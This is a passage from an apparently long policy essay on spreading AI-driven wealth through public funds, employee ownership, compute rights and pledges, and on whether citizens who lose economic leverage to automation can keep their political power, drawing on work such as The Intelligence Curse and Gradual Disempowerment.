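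If people can sell the shares in their accounts, ownership may not stay widely spread. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and financiers gained control of the companies. A public fund prevents this by not letting people sell their share, but that also means they can't use it to start a business or pay for an emergency.

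### Employee ownership and cooperatives

About 15 million Americans take part in employee stock ownership plans, in which a trust holds company shares for the staff and pays them out when they leave or retire. O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé combined 102 samples of firms in a 2016 meta-analysis and found that companies with employee ownership performed slightly better than others. But the plans carry a serious risk, because a worker can lose a job and savings at the same time. United Airlines employees took pay cuts in the 1990s in exchange for 55% of the company, which went bankrupt in 2002.

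Employee ownership works less well when AI reduces the number of employees. If the translation agency had given shares only to its current staff, the four people who remained after the cuts would have collected all the later gains. Huang and Manning suggest that truck drivers could receive shares in the driverless trucking companies that replace them, so people who no longer work in the industry would be included.

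Workers in a cooperative control the business as well as own it. Mondragon, a federation of cooperatives in Spain, employs about 70,000 people. When its appliance maker Fagor went bankrupt in 2013, Mondragon moved many of the worker-owners to other cooperatives or into early retirement. They still lost most of what they had invested in Fagor. Mondragon could find new jobs for them because its other businesses needed people, but it might not be able to do that if AI reduced the need for workers in all of them at once.

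Cooperatives are also better suited to using AI than to developing it. To match the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in one funding round, each of Mondragon's 70,000 workers would have had to contribute about $930,000.

### Rights to computing power

Computing power is another form of capital that people could own. In 2024 Altman suggested giving everybody a share of a future AI model's computing capacity, to use, sell or donate. Huang and Manning propose running computing as a public utility, with basic allocations for citizens and organizations, but expect this to need difficult international coordination. Existing public schemes are much narrower. For example, a US pilot programme that began in 2024 gives computing time to researchers and teachers.

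At today's scale, an allocation of computing would be small. Anthropic's annual spending on computing and infrastructure, at its third-quarter 2026 rate, would come to about $116 per American. The allocation's future value would depend on whether people had a right to a fixed number of computing hours, which get cheaper every year, or to a fixed percentage of total capacity, which grows as companies build more data centres. People who had no use for the computing could rent it out and receive income much like a dividend.

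### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. Companies that sign it would promise to donate part of their profits if those profits became enormous. In one illustrative version, a company gives 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion, so on operating profits of $310 billion, NVIDIA would owe $1.9 billion, or about 23 cents per person worldwide.

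Signing the pledge to share huge profits costs a company little while such profits are unlikely, so companies should be easier to persuade early. No leading AI company has publicly signed it, and Huang and Manning doubt that a company that became so rich would keep its promise.

OpenAI's history supports their doubt. In 2019 the company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the charity that controlled it. When it restructured in 2025, it replaced these capped stakes with ordinary shares, which have no such limit. The charity received a 26% stake and a right to more shares if the share price rises a great deal.

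### Foundations and public benefit companies

OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board. Its stake in the company was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured, and it has committed $25 billion to health research and protection against risks from AI. The foundation decides who benefits from this money, and the public has no claim to a payment.

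Legal control may also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the right to dismiss him but could not have kept the company together afterwards.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. An independent trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. However, a company can easily give up public benefit status. Elon Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up the status the following year.

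### Expropriation and investment

Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026) describes the Sanders bill as seizing property. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, but not when it taxes. A court would have to decide whether a charge that a company can pay only with half of its own shares counts as a tax. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, expects that companies or shareholders could challenge the bill in court on this question, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

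The bill defends the tax by describing AI as a public resource, because developers trained their models on books, art, code and conversations from millions of people. This is a reasonable argument for giving the public some share of those developers. It does not justify setting the share at half, or including robot makers and chip companies whose products depend much less on other people's writing.

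American Action Forum also expects public stakes to slow innovation. The Sanders bill would reduce the reward for new investment because it would apply to every company that later reaches $200 million in sales. A surprise tax on existing shares would not have this effect if investors believed it would never be repeated. Suppose an investor puts $100 into a start-up that has a one-in-ten chance of becoming worth $1,500 to them, and otherwise fails. The investment is worth $150 on average without the tax, but only $75 with it, because the fund takes half of the investment's value if the start-up succeeds and bears none of the loss if it fails.

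The matching rule would affect large companies too. If a company sold $10 billion of new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free, which would cost its existing private shareholders about $5 billion. Those shareholders would break even only if the company turned the $10 billion into $20 billion of value. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting profits, but fast-growing AI developers depend heavily on selling shares. A fund that paid for new shares like any other investor would not create this problem.

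### A shareholder that is also the regulator

Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to restrict the company's models. OpenAI made its offer only days after Washington delayed one of its models. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. The Sanders bill would forbid the fund from rescuing failing companies.

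The conflict grows as people depend more on the money. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 1%, the Sanders fund's payment would fall by about $8 a person, which few voters would notice. If people lived on a payment of $20,000 a year, the same rule would cost each of them $200 a year, and a rule that halved the companies' value would cost them $10,000.

Owning half of every competitor creates another conflict of interest. Price cuts mostly move money from one of the fund's companies to another, or from the fund to customers, so the fund would earn more if the companies competed less. The Sanders bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors' behaviour. The American Action Forum doubts anyone could enforce this, because the fund's directors would have the same instructions at every company. Norway avoids most of this problem by owning a small share of each company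 and leaving regulation to other governments.

### Concentrated risk

A fund that holds only AI shares can lose value quickly. On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index, which contains many technology companies, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

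A similar fall across the Sanders fund would wipe out $1.75 trillion and eventually reduce the yearly payment from $820 to about $620. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would owe nothing, but the public would bear half of the loss. The bill bases each payment on the fund's average value over one year, whereas Alaska uses a five-year average, which gives people more time to adjust.

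Spreading the money more widely reduces this risk but does not remove it. Norway's fund, for example, lost 23% in 2008. A fund concentrated in AI companies does have one advantage as insurance, because its payments would rise if those companies made large profits by replacing workers. If AI disappointed investors, the payments would shrink, but more people would still have their wages.

That insurance could fail if AI replaced many workers while competition kept the developers' profits low. The savings would then go to firms that use AI and to their customers. A fund that also owned shares in ordinary businesses, as OpenAI's document suggests, would receive some of those gains.

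## Whether people without economic leverage can keep their share

A basic income or a dividend from a public fund lasts only as long as those in power keep paying it. Until now, workers have been able to insist on their share because they can strike or take their skills elsewhere, and because governments need their taxes and their service in armies and offices. "The Turing Trap" warns that full automation would take this leverage away.

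As the labour share of income falls, governments depend less on workers for revenue. At tax rates of 30% on wages and 17.5% on profits, a government gets 72% of its revenue from wages when the labour share is 60%, but only 16% when it is 10%. Strikes also lose their force if a machine can do the strikers' work for less than their wages, because the employer saves money every day they stay out. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a worst case in which AI companies could cut a country off from software it depends on, with the effect of a national strike.

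### Why rulers shared power

How much losing economic leverage matters depends on why ordinary people gained political power. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), von Knebel reviews the research and finds three main explanations. The first is that rulers needed mass armies and the taxes to pay for them. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. The second is that industrial employers needed educated workers. The third is that economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor and made capital easier to move, so the rich had less to fear from voters who might tax them. AI could remove the need for soldiers and educated workers, and widen the gap again. Capital might stay mobile, but this reassures owners only because it limits how much voters can tax them.

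Von Knebel sees less support for the idea that rulers gave way because they feared revolt, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Gun ownership is a weak test of that idea, because general strikes and mass protests need few guns. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* also traces citizens' leverage to industrial work, taxes and war, but notes that no single theory of what caused democracy is accepted.

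### The Intelligence Curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a country that gets its income from AI with one that gets it from oil. It argues that governments invest in people because people produce revenue and can remove their rulers through votes or revolt. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource, depends little on its people for revenue. It needs a road from the wells to the port, but a better school earns it almost nothing. AI could weaken the incentive to invest in people further, because machines could also replace the officials and soldiers an oil state still needs. AI also does not run out as oil does, so rulers would have less reason to develop other industries.

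Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the corporate tax share towards the oil states' figures as a sign that the intelligence curse was beginning.

"The Intelligence Curse" proposes three kinds of remedy. Better defences against AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks would give governments less reason to centralise control of AI. Tools that augment people, along with cheap open models, would keep more people economically relevant. Stronger institutions, with campaign finance reform and faster courts and legislatures, would help voters override the incentives to neglect people whose labour is no longer needed. The paper also proposes banning AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

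Drago and Laine concede that augmentation is only a temporary fix, meant to give ownership of AI time to spread. In April 2025 they expected to have at least a few years, partly because AI was still poor at long tasks. Agents have since improved quickly at such tasks, so there may be less time than they hoped. For the longer term, they suggest personal AI agents that learn their user's judgement and earn money for the user. Such an agent would earn more than its computing costs only if the user's judgement added something other agents lacked. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs to build models of this kind, and the company has since joined the AI company Thinking Machines, according to MATS's *Luke Drago*.

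### Gradual disempowerment and the inequality loop

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if nobody set out to take it from them. People influence the economy through their work and what they buy. If AI does the work, wages fall and businesses have less reason to produce what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. AI may also give governments so much influence over culture and behaviour that people find it harder to organise. Companies and ministries hand decisions to AI because rivals that do so perform better, so eventually even the owners may lose control. Kulveit and colleagues stress that AI systems which faithfully follow their designers' intentions would not prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

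Bell and Korinek start from inequality instead in *AI's Economic Peril* (2023). Their 2024 summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy*, explains that high inequality gives elites more influence and feeds corruption, populism and discontent. This weakens democracy, which then does less to limit inequality, and the added inequality weakens democracy further. If, for example, each one-point rise in the Gini coefficient weakened policy enough to add another half point, an AI shock of four points would grow to eight. If each point added a full point or more, the rise would continue until something else stopped it. This process can also work in reverse, so reforms that strengthen democracy could reduce inequality by more than their direct effect.

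If every citizen held the same number of shares in AI companies, there would be much less inequality to set off Bell and Korinek's loop. The government would still need citizens' money, which it could collect by taxing their dividends, but it would have little financial reason to educate them, so part of Drago and Laine's problem would remain. Companies could still hand their decisions to AI, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues fear. But Bell and Korinek's loop could begin while most people still have jobs, whereas the other two mechanisms become serious only when machines replace a large part of human work.

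### Paying workers or repressing them

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model what owners would do if they controlled the state and feared a revolt. Each potential rebel has imperfect information about how strong the regime is. A revolt succeeds if the share of potential rebels who join is at least θ, so a higher θ means a stronger regime. The set-up implies that the strongest regime a revolt can bring down has

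θ = 1 − (w + c)/b

Here w is the wage a rebel gives up, and c covers the other costs of joining. The reward for taking part in a successful revolt, b, rises with owners' income per worker. Suppose c is zero and b is four times owners' income per worker. If the labour share falls from 60% to 30%, this θ rises from 0.63 to 0.89, so a revolt can topple much stronger regimes.

Owners can respond to the threat of revolt with public services that rebels would risk losing, or with repression. Repression costs a fixed share of output, while buying peace gets more expensive as automation reduces labour's share of income. Suppose workers stay calm if they receive 40% of income, and repression costs 15%. With a labour share of 35%, owners need to give up only 5% of income, so they pay. If the labour share falls to 20%, they would have to give up 20%, so they choose repression. In the full model, growing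 capital eventually leads to repression unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. A country that starts as a democracy ends up with a coup that the owners support.

The result holds when firms can also create new tasks for people. This is awkward for Acemoglu, a leading advocate of new tasks, but it covers only tasks that firms choose to create, not what a democratic government might achieve by steering. The model also leaves out soldiers who refuse orders. Actual government responses have varied more. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr note that Mexico's government repressed miners who feared displacement, while American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners.

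### What oil has done to governments

Most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not, according to a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that Drago and Laine cite. Norway fits this pattern. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to its finance ministry, points out that it already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press when it found oil. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can share out a windfall. But because Norwegians still work, strike and pay taxes, it is much weaker evidence that a democracy can survive without needing its workers.

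Autocracies with similar resource income have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who made this comparison, conclude that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI surveillance and drones to remove the threat.

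Researchers also disagree about how general the resource curse is. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found in 2011 that oil did not usually make countries more autocratic. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared after the 1970s, when governments took control of the oil from foreign companies and began to collect the income themselves. If they are right, a large public AI fund risks making a government less dependent on its citizens. Individual accounts carry less of that risk, since the government would have to tax people to get the money.

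### Pensioners and poor families

Pensioners have little economic leverage, yet they have done well. Carvalho writes that advanced economies built welfare states, including pensions, to stave off socialist revolution, and that these commitments kept growing after the threat had passed. Pensioners' votes help explain why. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in the 2020 presidential election, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that American pensioners have no contractual right to Social Security, but Congress has been very reluctant to cut the benefits of people who already receive them.

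Poor families with children had fewer allies. In 1996 Congress ended their guarantee of federal cash aid. That year, 68 families received aid for every 100 in poverty, and by 2020 about 21 did. Most workers expect to grow old but not to need welfare. A payment that nearly everyone receives should therefore be safer from cuts than one for people who have lost their jobs to AI. Both examples come from a country that still needed most of its workers. They show what votes can protect while elections work, but not whether elections would keep working if most workers were no longer needed.

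### Whether votes and abundance are enough

*AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) suggests that growth and the capacity of democratic governments to respond may offset AI's harmful effects in advanced democracies. With growth, a basic income would take a smaller share of output. A basic income of $21,900 takes about 24% of output when output is $90,000 per person, but 2.4% if output is ten times larger. Whether that would prevent unrest depends on what people want. In *Automation and Repression*, workers compare their wages with what owners receive, so growth alone doesn't calm them. If people mostly care about living well, a payment could become much cheaper than repression.

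People who live on such a payment would also have more time for politics. In *Income and the (Eventual) Rise of Democracy* (2025), Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues model citizens who divide their time between earning and political activism. In their model, higher wages can reduce political liberties in poor countries because people choose to work more. A payment that doesn't depend on work would not have that effect. But Drago and Laine argue that wealth does not end greed or rivalry between states, and that a country which taxes its AI industry to fund a basic income could fall behind one that doesn't. Elections could also continue but decide little. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), Jackson and Woolley warn that concentrated wealth and power could leave only the façade of democracy.

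Some critics doubt that human control should always be the goal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to AI that shares their aims could increase their effective control. It also suggests that societies might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge. This hope is reasonable while voters can still change course, but it depends on whose aims the AI follows.

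Keeping people in jobs that machines could do would not restore their leverage. If the law made a company employ 100 people it didn't need, a strike by those workers would cost the company nothing and might save it their wages. Bell and Korinek similarly warn against making social benefits depend on work. But some jobs give people power even if machines could do them better, because the law requires a person's consent. For example, a police officer who has to approve the use of an armed drone can refuse.

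### How hard each arrangement is to undo

| Arrangement | How a government could undo it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | A budget vote or a veto | Alaska's governor halved the oil dividend in 2016 |
| Constitutional right | An amendment, a new constitution or compliant courts | Illinois judges blocked pension cuts in 2015, but Hungary's ruling party replaced the whole constitution in 2011 |
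| Individually held assets | Seizure or heavy taxes | Hungary took over most private pension savings in 2010 and 2011 |
| Dispersed control of AI | Restrictions on chips, electricity or new models | Largely untested |

Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's oil fund but not the dividend it pays residents, and in 2017 the state's highest court upheld the governor's power to cut that dividend. Illinois's constitution bars the state from reducing public employees' pensions, so the state's supreme court struck down a law to cut them. Such a guarantee can still fail when the government can't pay. Michigan's constitution also protects public pensions, but Detroit's retirees lost part of theirs when the city went bankrupt.

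A seizure of private assets is visible, and American courts can require compensation for it. But Hungary's government barely needed to seize private pension accounts, because it told savers that they would lose future state pension rights if they kept their accounts. Control of AI is harder to take back in one sense, because nobody can recall every downloaded copy of a model. Still, a copy quickly loses its value if its owner can't get the chips to run it or if newer models are much better.

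When a right is established may matter as much as its form. Adopting or repealing a US constitutional amendment requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The fastest amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, took about three months in 1971. The government was then drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam, which made it hard to argue that they were too young to vote. They kept the vote after the draft ended two years later.
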